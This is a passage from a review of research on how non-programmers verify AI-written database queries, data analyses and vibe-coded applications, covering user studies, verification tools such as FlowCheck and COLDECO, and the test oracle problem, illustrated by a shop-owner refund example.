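The 84% doesn't show that non-experts could choose a program this way. Participants who answered both tests correctly still had three or four suggestions left, and they had to read or run the code to choose between them. In one task, two participants supplied the right outputs but still picked the wrong code. A non-expert would need to answer more tests, until all the remaining suggestions behaved the same way.

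More tests do help in simulations. On a set of short Python exercises, GPT-4's first suggestion was correct 67% of the time without TiCoder, 82% after one answer and 84% after five. But the simulated user never made a mistake, so Fakhoury and colleagues treat these gains as an upper limit. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) chose test cases by expected information gain, as APEL does, and got more accurate code from fewer questions. A program that knew the correct outputs answered the questions in that study too.

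### Examples, rules and multiple choice

A test covers only one input, so approving a general rule instead could save time, but people seem to be bad at judging such rules. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's output. Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident about both, at roughly 4 out of 5. Explanations in ordinary language didn't improve their accuracy overall, and poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation.

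In one case from the paper, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The AI's assertion is meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skips every pair of equal numbers. People can easily miss this error in code, but they are much more likely to notice it in an example, because almost anyone can tell that 5 and 5 are less than 1 apart. Nobody has compared code and examples on the same errors, but the contrast with TiCoder's tests suggests that non-experts should see examples wherever possible.

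Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, tried something in between. Their tool, Socrates, describes a situation in words and lists a few ways the program could behave. For instance, if a table has several rows for the same user, should the program return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original row? The shop owner could similarly choose whether an order sent in two parcels should count once or twice.

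Socrates looks for a simple situation in which many candidates behave differently, and sorts the candidates into at most four groups of roughly equal size. Each group becomes an answer choice. If the largest group contains 40% of the candidates, any answer removes at least 60%.

In a study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to give the correct output for a specific input. The gap was seven points for tasks with tables (93.8% and 86.7%) and much larger for tasks with photographs and nested data. Participants had to type out the table outputs themselves, whereas APEL lets people pick an output from a list, so the result doesn't show that Socrates would do better than APEL.

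Socrates also found the right program in all 157 simulated tasks, while earlier tools failed on up to 36% of the tasks in one category. Most of those failures happened because the earlier tools compared candidates only on a fixed set of inputs, so they couldn't distinguish programs that differed only on other inputs. However, the simulated user always answered correctly, and the right program was always among the candidates. Socrates, like TiCoder, removes candidates outright, so a wrong answer can eliminate the right program. If a real user answers 88.5% of questions correctly and her mistakes are independent, she has a 78% chance of keeping the right program through two questions and a 69% chance through three.

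*Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that picks the question with the highest expected information gain, much like APEL, but asks it in words and assumes that the answer is right. One of its questions is whether "after 2020" means "> 2020" or "≥ 2020". Some people would find it easier to say whether an employee who joined in June 2020 belongs on the list.

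The other system, PleaSQLarify (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026), groups candidate queries that do the same thing, asks the user about the most informative difference between the groups, and displays the remaining interpretations. In a study with 12 participants, it helped people recognise readings of their question that they hadn't thought of. APEL's participants could only choose between readings of somebody else's question, but a person who sees a second reading of her own question may realise that she hadn't decided what she wanted.

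## How well do non-programmers check AI-written data analyses?

The students who used APEL could judge a query from a few rows because they could work out the right answer for those rows. A data analysis is often harder to check this way. An AI may clean the data, build a model to predict next month's sales and recommend a price, and each step involves choices that someone else might make differently. Chatbots often summarise those choices in a few paragraphs. People without technical training miss many of the flaws in such summaries, even after a warning that the AI often makes mistakes. Seeing the data might help them, but the studies that displayed data mostly recruited people who could already program or analyse data.

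### Judging an analysis from its description

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) surveyed people who work in marketing, sales or business development. None had professional experience in programming or data science, but all had a degree and used marketing data for business decisions at least monthly. Most also used tools such as ChatGPT to analyse data at least once a week. They resemble the shop owner much more than most participants in the database query studies do.

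In the first survey, ten people read eight analyses of 27 weeks of marketing and sales data from a made-up television company. The tasks included explaining why sales suddenly peaked on certain dates and finding the best price. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, wrote and ran code for each task and then described its methods and results. Virk and Liu hid the code and corrected any description that didn't match it, whereas real users can't be sure that the description matches the code.

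Every analysis had at least one flaw. A note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants restated the AI's method in their own words, then listed its shortcomings. The base pay was $8, with a $6 bonus for the three best performers, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of what they missed.

Virk and Liu sorted the flaws by the knowledge that someone would need to spot them:

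| Knowledge needed | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|
| Technical | The AI sets aside too little data to test its predictions |
| Marketing | The AI explains peaks in sales without considering holidays |
| Neither | The AI reports its accuracy as a number that is hard to interpret |

A flaw can belong to more than one category. Virk and Liu also call a flaw safety-critical if missing it could lead to a bad decision, such as relying on a very inaccurate sales forecast.

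Participants didn't consistently detect any of the flaws. Many flaws had only one person who noticed them, and all ten people missed some of the safety-critical ones. They weren't helpless with technical material, though. Of the 79 flaws that Virk and Liu count across all participants, 72% involved technical content, 33% involved marketing and 41% needed neither kind of knowledge. (These percentages fit a total of 54 better than 79, perhaps because they count each distinct flaw once.)

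Participants also missed flaws in their own field, so lack of technical training can't be the whole explanation. Most didn't notice that the AI had ignored the seasons when it explained the sales peaks. In another task, the AI looked for the conditions that would maximise sales, but considered only values within the company's past range. Nobody pointed out that the company could spend more on advertising than ever before. A data scientist might defend this limit, since a model's predictions are least reliable outside the data it was trained on. In the same task, the AI also tried to optimise how often people saw a competitor's online adverts, which is harder to defend because the company can't control that.

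Participants noticed what the AI had done wrong more often than what it had left out. One task was to add variables that would help predict sales, and no participant named a variable that the AI should have added. For example, the AI left out the delayed effect of marketing, although an advert this week may sell a television next month. To catch an omission like this, readers have to think of the missing step themselves.

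Some objections were wrong. One manager wanted the AI to use more data for testing its model than for training it. Virk and Liu don't report how many objections were wrong, and every analysis contained a flaw, so we can't tell from the survey how often people would reject a sound analysis.

### Steps and alternatives

Virk and Liu thought people might have missed so much because the AI's choices were hard to spot in a paragraph, or because people didn't realise that the AI could have chosen differently. For a second survey, they recruited 18 people under the same criteria and divided each description into short steps with headings. In half the tasks, each participant also saw two alternatives for each step, such as a different measure of accuracy.

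Steps made a substantial difference to only one flaw, in which the AI tested only a price of $1,000 when it had to find how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200.

| Format | Noticed that the AI tested only one price |
|---|---|
| Paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Steps | 8 of 9 |
| Steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

With groups this small, both differences could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.14 for steps against paragraphs and p = 0.13 for steps with and without alternatives). Counting everyone who saw steps, with or without alternatives, 12 of 18 noticed the flaw, not much better than the five of ten who noticed it in paragraphs. The second survey also used new AI responses, so the wording changed as well as the format.

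Alternatives had mixed effects. People who saw them found the most flaws in tasks 1, 3, 5 and 7, while people who saw only the steps found more in tasks 2, 4 and 8. Virk and Liu suggest that technical alternatives overwhelmed people in some tasks and encouraged critical thinking in others. The pattern could also come from how they assigned the two formats, which alternated for each participant. If the formats alternated task by task, the same nine people saw alternatives in the odd-numbered tasks and only steps in the even-numbered ones. If those nine happened to be better at finding flaws, the results would look like this even if the format had no effect.

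### What a description leaves out

Some participants asked for concrete data, such as a chart of the AI's forecasts. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". In that analysis, the AI had compared two prediction models and chosen the one with a mean squared error of about 134 million, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales. The square root, about 11,600, is roughly how far a typical prediction missed. Whether that is a large error depends on how much the company normally sells.

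A partial output would be much easier to judge. The AI had set aside a fifth of the data, about five weeks' worth, to test the models. If it had listed predicted and actual sales for those weeks side by side, a marketer could have seen how good the predictions were without knowing what a squared error is. Similarly, a table of the prices the AI tested would have shown that it tested only one.

Virk and Liu's results are therefore evidence about written explanations, and provide little evidence of how well the same people would do with partial outputs. The participants also judged fixed responses, whereas chatbot users can ask to see the forecasts, though they may not think to if the description already sounds reasonable.

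### Do people check the data or the procedure?

When people can see both the AI's method and its data, most seem to start with the method. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 employees of a large software company check analyses by Code Interpreter, a ChatGPT feature that writes and runs code. All had analyzed data before. Half worked mainly in spreadsheets, 13 could write simple programs at most, and one of those 13 had never written code.

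Participants saw the AI's explanation and code on one side of the screen. They could open the original data, the intermediate tables and the final result on the other side, and sort or filter each one. They couldn't ask the AI follow-up questions. They completed 52 checks in total, and the analysis was wrong in 39 of them.

Gu and colleagues distinguish between checking the procedure (what the AI did) and checking the data (whether the values make sense). Participants began with the procedure in 41 of the 52 checks, but the paper's list of checks shows that in 35 of those 41, they also used the tables from the start to help them follow the procedure. When they had noticed a possible problem but hadn't yet reached a verdict, they turned to the data 17 times out of 31.

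In the same list, people raised a possible problem in 28 of the 39 checks of a wrong analysis and in 6 of the 13 checks of a correct one. For wrong analyses, they did so in 24 of 31 checks when they started with the procedure and in 4 of 8 when they started with the data. These aren't detection rates, because someone who found an error and reached a verdict in one step wouldn't be counted as raising a problem first. Eight checks are far too few to show that starting with the data is worse.

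One program manager started with the data but still accepted a wrong answer from the AI. Asked how many items bought in November had been returned, the AI counted units, but the company wanted the number of different products. The manager went through the original data by hand, which could have exposed the error, but took their expectation of the right answer from the AI's explanation and code, so the AI's result matched it. Comparing a result with an expected answer is only a useful test if the expected answer doesn't come from the AI's own work.

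Several successful checks needed little or no technical knowledge:

- A program manager saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films.
- A technology strategist thought that 2,800 flights in a day sounded like too many.
- A finance manager checked whether a column of percentages added up to 100.

The participant who had never written code also did well at first, starting from the data and noticing a possible problem in an analysis of hotel rankings. We can't conclude much about non-experts from one person, but this case shows that someone can notice a possible problem without reading code.

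In another task, the AI had to find the five highest-rated Nivea products, but it left out products whose brand was "Nivea Men". A data scientist noticed that brand while looking through the data tables, and a software engineer filtered the original table to investigate the same omission. The AI's table of selected products would have been less useful for finding this error, because it contained only Nivea products.

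### Helper columns in a spreadsheet

A spreadsheet seems a good place to show intermediate results to people who can't read code. *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) presents an Excel tool that hides the AI's Python code and splits the calculation into "helper columns", each showing the result of one part.

In one example, the AI creates a column of people's initials from their first, middle and last names. Two people have no middle name, so their initials come out blank. The user can split the column into first letters and see that the calculation fails at the missing middle name. The tool also groups rows that the calculation treats the same way, for example by whether a value is missing or an intermediate step fails. It shows one "summary row" from each group, along with the group's size. The two blank results form their own group. In a table with thousands of rows, this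 grouping could reveal a rare error that a random sample would miss.

The 24 people who tried the tool came from 12 professions, and all had written spreadsheet formulas. Eighteen were at least moderately experienced programmers, so they weren't typical of people who need such a tool. Each participant did four tasks, two with helper columns and two without, and had up to seven minutes for each. Descriptions and summary rows were available in all four tasks.

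Two of the AI's calculations were correct, and participants recognised this in 43 of 48 attempts. The other two gave wrong results for a small number of rows. Participants diagnosed these calculations correctly in 20 of 48 attempts, reached a wrong diagnosis in 12 and ran out of time in 16. The faulty calculations were also more complicated, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from difficulty and how much from a tendency to accept results that look fine.

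Helper columns didn't clearly improve these results. In one faulty task, a chain of conditions was supposed to select popular television shows. Only 2 of 12 participants diagnosed the error with helper columns, compared with 7 of 12 without them. Ferdowsi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in wrong diagnoses, and they attribute the lack of improvement to time pressure and the complexity of the task. The error was in the last condition, so participants had to split the calculation four times to reach the relevant values, and each split added more columns to the screen.

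Participants still rated the columns 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness, much as the database users in Ning and colleagues' study liked stepwise results that didn't clearly improve their repairs. Participants found summary rows harder to understand, and some went back to reading the grid. A label such as "2 people have no middle name" might have helped, and one participant suggested that the tool explain how the groups differed.

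### Following the analysis as a diagram

*WaitGPT* (2024) presents a tool that draws an AI's analysis as a diagram while the code runs. The diagram has a box for each operation, and users can click on a table to see its rows. Bai, Huang and Li use a similar idea in the BobFlow system, arguing that chat makes intermediate steps hard to inspect.

The 12 people in the *WaitGPT* study were postgraduate students, most of them good at data analysis. They judged ten AI-written analyses, six of which contained an error. For each analysis, six people had the diagram and the other six had only the commented code.

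| The AI's mistake | Correct judgements with diagram | Correct judgements with code only |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted a column as text | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Left out a condition for grouping | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Left out a filter | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Kept duplicates (employee data) | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Kept duplicates (flight data) | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Summarised rows in the wrong way | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

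In total, people judged 24 of 36 faulty analyses correctly with the diagram and 21 of 36 without it. The difference comes entirely from the first mistake, sorting numbers as text. This mistake puts 95 above 120 because 9 comes after 1, and it is obvious in the sorted table. One participant praised the diagram for giving access to the table "right away".

Four of the six mistakes were steps the AI had left out. On these, participants were right in 14 of 24 cases with the diagram and 14 of 24 without it. The sample is small, but the result fits Virk and Liu's finding that people overlook omissions. The diagram had boxes only for steps the AI took. The duplicates were still in the tables, but to find them a participant had to suspect they were there or happen to see two matching rows.

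Ten of the 12 participants said the diagram made them more confident in the result. That gain in confidence seems large for three extra correct judgements. It may be partly justified, since participants also found the diagram less tiring than code, and one said tidy AI code made them less alert to logical errors.

### Pausing after each step

An assistant can also stop after each step and wait for the person to approve it. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, compared three interfaces with 18 people who were proficient in Python and regularly analysed data:

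- The conversational version did the whole analysis at once, like a chatbot.
- The phasewise version first listed its assumptions about the data, then wrote a plan, then ran all the code. Participants could edit each part.
- The stepwise version divided the task into small goals. It showed the assumptions, code and results for one goal before going on to the next.

Each participant did two tasks with each version. The researchers chose tasks that GPT-4 Turbo, the model behind all three versions, had failed in all ten trial runs with each version. They also told participants that they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes. Nevertheless, in 31 of 108 tasks, participants said they had finished when the analysis was still wrong. This happened in 13 of 36 tasks with the conversational version, 10 of 36 with the phasewise version and 8 of 36 with the stepwise version. These errors were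 less frequent with smaller steps, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61).

Participants felt more in control with both divided versions and found it easier to verify the results. The phasewise version overwhelmed some of them with information. The stepwise version let them concentrate on a few lines at a time, and one person felt less need to validate the result at the end because they had inspected each step. Skipping the final check is reasonable if the earlier checks were good, but a mistake missed in an early step could then go unnoticed.

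Participants could inspect intermediate tables in all three versions, so the study compares ways of dividing an analysis and doesn't test whether showing the tables helps. All participants inspected the tables, but they also relied heavily on reading the code line by line, which a non-expert couldn't do.

The shop owner could instead try what some participants in the study did. The AI's code sometimes went straight to the answer or overwrote a table, leaving nothing useful to inspect, so some participants told the AI to display more. One added a step that showed a couple of groups to check by hand. The divided versions also had a side panel where participants could ask about the data in ordinary language. They used it 82 times, about three-quarters of them to try to understand the data and its limitations. She could likewise ask how many orders there are, or whether any order appears twice.

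### Plans and unfinished spreadsheets

AI models and products have both changed since these experiments with data displays. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) studied 24 spreadsheet users working with an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that edits Excel workbooks by itself. In its Plan Mode, the agent asks clarifying questions, then proposes up to seven one-sentence steps. The user can edit the plan, run only the first few steps and look at the unfinished workbook before continuing. For example, someone who asks for a household budget might delete an irrelevant category for debt payments, then run the first four steps to check the budget so far. Microsoft has since added a Plan Mode to Excel Copilot.

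Participants did the same kinds of open-ended task with and without Plan Mode. They preferred having it, and with it they answered more questions at the start and asked for fewer changes afterwards. The finished workbooks were similar either way. Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether people noticed errors, so the study can't show whether running part of a plan helps people find them. Partial execution may suit spreadsheets particularly well, because people can read a half-finished budget, whereas a half-finished program often produces nothing useful.

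## How do non-programmers check applications that an AI builds for them?

Users can usefully check an unfinished application once part of it runs, and tools that build applications with AI are designed to reach that point quickly. The user asks for a feature, the AI changes the code, and the user opens the application and tries it. The partial output is the application's behaviour so far, including which screens appear, what they display and what happens after a click. If something looks wrong, the user tells the AI and tries again.

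In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by telling an AI what to do. He said he accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back to the AI without comment, which usually fixed the errors. If that fails, Karpathy can read the code, but a shop owner who has an AI build her order system can't. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) analysed more than eight hours of video of programmers working this way. The programmers judged the AI's work by scanning the code and testing the application. None of the videos showed a non-programmer, who could only test the application.

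Testing is sometimes easy because the application obviously fails. Stack Overflow's *a new worst coder has entered the chat* (2025) is a first-hand account of vibe coding by a writer with no knowledge of code. The writer asked for a joke application for reviewing bad bathrooms and got one in about ten minutes, with a rating scale and a place to leave reviews. It didn't work at all, and error messages appeared almost immediately. Faults in applications that seem to work matter more here because they are easier to miss.

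### What clicking through an application tests

Each thing the user tries tests one path through the code. Suppose the shop's checkout depends on five choices with two options each, such as delivery or collection, and discount code or no code. That makes 32 combinations, and one trial order tests one of them. If the total is wrong only for collected orders with a discount code, the owner won't know until someone places one. Queries are easier in this respect, because an intermediate table can include every order the shop has ever had. With an application, she has to think of the cases herself. (TiCoder at least proposed the tests that its users approved.)

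People mostly try ordinary cases. In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) watched 19 students build a household budget application in Replit, a vibe coding platform that doesn't display the code by default. Nine students were taking an introductory programming course and ten an advanced software engineering course, so all had more training than the shop owner. After half an hour of training, they had an hour to build an application for setting a monthly budget, dividing it into categories, entering expenses and comparing them with the budget.

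The students interacted with the running application 1,164 times, or about once a minute each:

- 1,067 times, they tried something typical, such as entering a normal expense.
- 71 times, they reloaded the page, usually because Replit had a technical problem.
- 26 times, they tried an edge case, which is an unusual or invalid input such as a negative number or an empty field.

Nine of the 19 students never tried an edge case, and none wrote a unit test, a short program that runs one part of the code and compares the result with an expected answer. Geng and colleagues think many students were too busy with bugs in basic features to try unusual inputs. They are less likely to have skipped edge cases because they hadn't been taught about them, since even the introductory course covered them. Someone who has never heard of edge cases would probably try even fewer. The study counted actions and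 doesn't report how many faults remained at the end of the hour, so it can't show how much the missing tests mattered.

The students also had to tell the AI what they found, and 230 of their 377 prompts were about errors. Prompts that gave the AI almost nothing to use, such as "it's still not working", made up an average of 29% of prompts in the introductory group and 8% in the advanced group. Only one of the nine introductory students referred to specific code in a prompt, compared with seven of the ten advanced students. But even someone who can't read code can write a useful report by describing what they did and what went wrong, such as "I entered 40 under Food and the total stayed at 0".

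Four students gave up on repairs and started over, three of them to give the AI simpler requests. Restarting may well be sensible when repairs keep failing, but the student then has to recheck everything.

### What people say about their own checking

Studies of people with less training than these students rely on what they say they do. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, reviewed 101 blog posts, articles and other online sources about vibe coding, by or about both programmers and non-programmers. They extracted 132 accounts of how people checked the result:

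| What the account describes | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Skipping tests and review | 48 |
| Testing or editing the code by hand | 38 |
| Trusting the code without checking it | 24 |
| Asking the AI to find its own mistakes | 13 |
| Returning errors to the AI instead of debugging | 6 |
| Running the program and treating success as proof that it is correct | 2 |
| Failing to check because the code was too confusing | 1 |

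Running the program and hoping for the best is probably more common than the figure of two accounts suggests, because the categories overlap. The review counts relying only on whether the program runs as skipping tests and review, so many of the 48 accounts in that category probably describe much the same behaviour. The table also counts passages of text instead of people, and people who write about vibe coding online may not be typical.

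The same researchers then surveyed 162 vibe coders, 54 in each of three groups, in *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026). Non-developers had no formal training or professional experience in programming. Novices had done tutorials, coursework or small projects, and professionals had worked with code in a job or in research. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the median rating for each group.

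| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I prompt the AI again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I run the code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |

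The differences between groups were statistically significant for only the first two statements. In a separate question, about 45% of professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and only non-developers said they never do.

The three groups were similarly aware of the risk, and all tended to agree that AI-generated code sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly. Fawzy and colleagues suggest that people may see a risk without being able to act on it. They present this as a hypothesis because the survey didn't observe anyone at work.

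It's hard to know what the non-developers meant by careful testing or review. They agreed with that statement about as much as professionals did, although many can't review code the way a professional can. Some may have meant clicking through the program. The survey also covered more than applications, since 52% of the non-developers wrote small scripts with AI and only 31% built web or mobile applications.

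The differences between groups were no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had been vibe coding, and how much they coded without AI. People who coded more without AI reported checking more often. Training may still matter, because coding without AI is a large part of what separates the groups. Nearly half of the non-developers never did it, while about half of the professionals did it for at least 11 hours a week.

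### How a new feature breaks an old one

Each request adds to what the application should do, and earlier requests usually still apply. In *Position: Vibe Coding Needs Vibe Reasoning*, Mitchell and Shaaban (2025) point out that the user sees little of how the parts of the code depend on each other. A change to one part can therefore alter another that nobody mentioned. They cite benchmarks in which AI systems did much worse at coding over several requests than in one, mainly because the systems failed to update all the code that a change affected.

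Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, looked for such failures before designing a tool to catch them. They used Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable, a commercial vibe coding product, to each build four applications: a scheduler for workshop speakers, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. Each application went through four stages, in which the AI built it, added a feature, reorganised the code and changed a feature. The researchers gave every system the same prompts and checked each version by hand against expectations they had written down in advance. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and every system.

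In the scheduler, a speaker could occupy only one slot. A later request allowed several speakers in the same slot, and all three systems then dropped the original rule. A user who had just made that request would probably add a second speaker to a slot, see that it worked and move on. To find the fault, she would have to try booking one speaker into two slots and check whether the application allows it. She may have tested that weeks ago and see no reason to test it again.

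Other breakages were easier to see. When the systems turned the task board into a whiteboard, the cards stopped showing their status in all three versions. Anyone who remembered the old cards could notice this just by looking. The same change removed a rule that a task couldn't go straight from "not started" to "finished". That was much less obvious because everything on the screen still worked.

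Rechecking every feature after each change would catch more of these faults, but the work grows quickly. Suppose each request adds one feature that takes a minute to try. Over 20 requests, trying only the newest feature takes 20 minutes, while trying every feature after every request takes 210 minutes. Programmers avoid much of this work by writing tests that a computer can repeat.

### Stating what a click should do

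Vir and colleagues' tool, FlowCheck, lets people write repeatable checks without reading code. The user states a rule about the application, and the tool examines the code to see whether the rule holds.

One of their examples is a shop with a discount code. The customer enters the code, clicks "Apply" and sees the message "Discount applied!" The program has calculated the lower total but never displays or saves it. FlowCheck would handle this as follows:

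1. It scans the application's code and gives a label to every button, input box and other element that lacks one.
2. The user opens her application with FlowCheck's controls on top. She fills in the template "When I take [action], these update: [component]" by clicking on the discount box or button and then on the total. She can also choose from a list of stored data and outside services, or have an AI propose rules.
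3. FlowCheck translates her choices into a formal rule. Written out in words, it is

$$P(\text{the total changes, using the code entered} \mid \text{the user clicks Apply}) = 1$$

4. It turns the rule into queries over a database that describes the structure of the program. (This is CodeQL, an existing tool for analysing code.) Here the queries ask whether the click can change the total, whether it does so on every path through the code, and whether the new total depends on the discount code.
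5. It reports whether the rule passed or failed. This one fails because the click changes only the message.

A 1 means that the effect must always follow the action, and a 0 means that it must never follow, so the rules don't involve chance despite the notation.

The main weakness of clicking through an application is that it tests only the cases the user tries. FlowCheck makes up for this by checking every path without running the application. In a booking application that the researchers tested, the total cost updated for up to four guests but not for more, so someone who tried a booking for two would see nothing wrong. FlowCheck's result doesn't depend on which number of guests the user tries.

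To measure accuracy, the researchers had Claude Code build four applications modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack, and wrote 14 to 21 rules for each. They then had an AI introduce faults that broke 30 of the rules. FlowCheck detected all 30 and raised no false alarms. The researchers also asked three AI models to find bugs in the same code. The best found 26, and most attempts found far fewer. With the most detailed prompt, the models often identified a fault but then classified it as deliberate. For instance, one model reported that a limit on quantities was probably meant for only some products, something the shop's owner would know.

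The comparison favours FlowCheck because it received the exact rules that the faults would break, while the models received at most a list of features and a checklist of edge cases. FlowCheck's perfect score therefore shows that it can check a rule once somebody has stated it. Vir and colleagues plan to test the tool with users but haven't yet, so it's unclear whether non-experts would think of the rules that matter or can write good ones.

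Writing a good rule may be hard. Taken literally, the discount rule would also fail a shop that correctly leaves the total unchanged when a customer enters an invalid code. FlowCheck lets users attach conditions to rules, but they have to think of the case of an invalid code themselves. A rule can also pass when the result is wrong, because FlowCheck checks where a value comes from and doesn't do the arithmetic. A discount of 80% instead of 20% could pass, so users still have to check the number.

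FlowCheck's rules can fully cover 11 of the 23 failures in the earlier study. Some of the others involve dragging or swiping, which are hard to check without running the program. FlowCheck also can't fully check applications built with React or Vue, two common frameworks for web pages, because much of the page doesn't exist until the code runs. The researchers avoided frameworks in their test applications.

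### Faults that normal use doesn't reveal

Some faults appear the first time anyone uses a feature, while others appear only in a deliberate test or never appear on screen.

| Fault | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Clicking on a picture opens a different one | Using the feature once |
| The speaker list and schedule disappear | Reloading the page |
| A bank account can start with a negative balance | Entering a value that nobody should enter |
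| Customers can see each other's orders | Logging in as a second customer |
| The code contains a password | Reading or scanning the code |

The first two faults come from Vir and colleagues' study. In Lovable's version of the scheduler, the user could work on the schedule and see every entry, but lost them all when the page reloaded. A shop owner whose application had the same fault could enter orders all day and lose them when she closed the browser. In the image galleries, all three systems saved favourites by position instead of by picture, so different pictures could appear as favourites after a reload. The list would still look full, which makes this fault easier to miss than an empty schedule.

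*VibeContract* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 Instant to build a cash machine program with a one-line request. The code that creates an account didn't check that the balance was zero or more, or that the account number and PIN were valid. Someone who opened an account with a balance of 100 and a normal PIN would see no sign of a problem. Trying a balance of -100 would reveal the missing balance check, but Geng and colleagues' students rarely tried such edge cases.

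Exposed data is harder to notice, because the application can work perfectly for its owner. The 2025 review by Fawzy and colleagues cites documented cases of vibe-coded applications that had passwords or access keys written directly into the code, and others that didn't check who a user was or what that user was allowed to see. If those checks are missing, the owner still sees all the orders when she logs in, as she should. Logging in as a customer might reveal that customers can see them too. Even that test could miss the fault if the screen hides other people's orders but the server still sends them to anyone who requests them directly.

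Trained people find such problems when they look for them. DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) reports on more than 15 applications that researchers at Columbia University built with five AI tools. The researchers deliberately tested security as well as ordinary features, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns, including security vulnerabilities and errors in managing data.

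*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) traces how individual vulnerabilities got into applications, using the vulnerable code, the history of changes that produced it and any comments beside it. None of this is visible to someone using the application. The shop owner could ask an AI to look for vulnerabilities in her order system, but if it found none, she couldn't tell whether it was right by clicking through the application.

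## Which errors stay hidden when the intended meaning is unclear?

Suppose the AI has removed the faulty join, and the shop owner's query now simply adds up the orders table:

```
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders;
```

The query returns 200, and the table has the four orders she expected, with the right amounts. But the shop has refunded order D, worth 20, and records refunds in a separate table that this query doesn't use. If she meant sales after refunds, the total should be 180.

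Nothing she could inspect looks wrong. The row count matches, no order appears twice, and 200 is a sensible answer to "What were total sales?" If the query has a fault, it is that it doesn't subtract refunds. Virk and Liu's marketers noticed omissions less often than mistakes in what the AI had done. This omission is even harder to notice because it is a fault only if the owner meant sales after refunds.

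### Why more data may not help

The argument that inspecting outputs can't catch such errors has three premises:

1. An output is right or wrong only relative to a meaning. The total of 200 is right for sales before refunds and wrong for sales after refunds.
2. If two readings of a question give the same output on the data shown, that output can't tell a checker which reading the query follows.
3. If the person hasn't chosen between the readings, more data alone won't choose for her.

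If all three are true, a query can pass every check of its partial outputs and still answer a different question from the one the person meant.

More data helps someone who knows what she wants. In a month without refunds, a query that subtracts refunds and one that ignores them return the same total. An owner who wants refunds subtracted might test the query that ignores them on that month, find no fault and save it for later use. Testing it on a month with a refund would let her catch the error if she saw the refund as well as the total. The total alone wouldn't alert her, because she doesn't know in advance what it should be.

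An owner who has never thought about refunds can't learn from the data whether a month's total should include refunded orders. The answer depends on what she needs the figure for. She might include order D to find out how busy the shop was, and leave it out to find out how much money the shop kept.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the owner hasn't decided whether refunded orders count as sales. People often have intentions they've never put into words. If someone had asked her yesterday, she might have immediately said "of course not." It's hard to tell whether an answer like that reveals an existing intention or creates a new one. This hardly matters for checking a query, because either way someone has to show her a refunded order.

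### Putting both totals on the screen

A tool could do this by showing both readings together and marking the order on which they differ:

| Order | Amount | Refunded | Sales before refunds | Sales after refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | No | 100 | 100 |
| B | 50 | No | 50 | 50 |
| C | 30 | No | 30 | 30 |
| **D** | **20** | **Yes** | **20** | **0** |
| Total | 200 | | 200 | 180 |

The owner can choose between these totals without knowing any SQL. The data don't determine which total she wants, but the table makes it hard to overlook that there is a choice. PleaSQLarify's display of alternative readings helped people in a similar way.

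If none of the AI's candidate programs account for refunds, they all return 200 and the owner has nothing to compare in the table. Even if she decides from order D that refunds should be subtracted, she still has to decide which month they count against. If a customer buys something in July and gets half the money back in August, the refund could reduce July's sales or August's.

### The test oracle problem

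A test oracle, the source testers use to judge whether a program's results are correct, has to come from outside that program. A definition quoted by DevelopSense, a website about software testing, gives a table of values and a hand calculation as examples, and covers checks of intermediate values as well as final ones. Testers often lack a suitable external source, which is known as the test oracle problem.

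*TerzoN* (Davis, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains that automatic testing tools only partly avoid this problem. Some tools check for obviously invalid results, such as a crash, without using the intended meaning, so they would accept both 200 and 180. Others treat the program's current behaviour as correct, so they can't detect errors that are already there. Tools that check general properties of the output can test correctness, but users have trouble thinking of properties and knowing whether they've chosen the right ones. FlowCheck has the same limitation.

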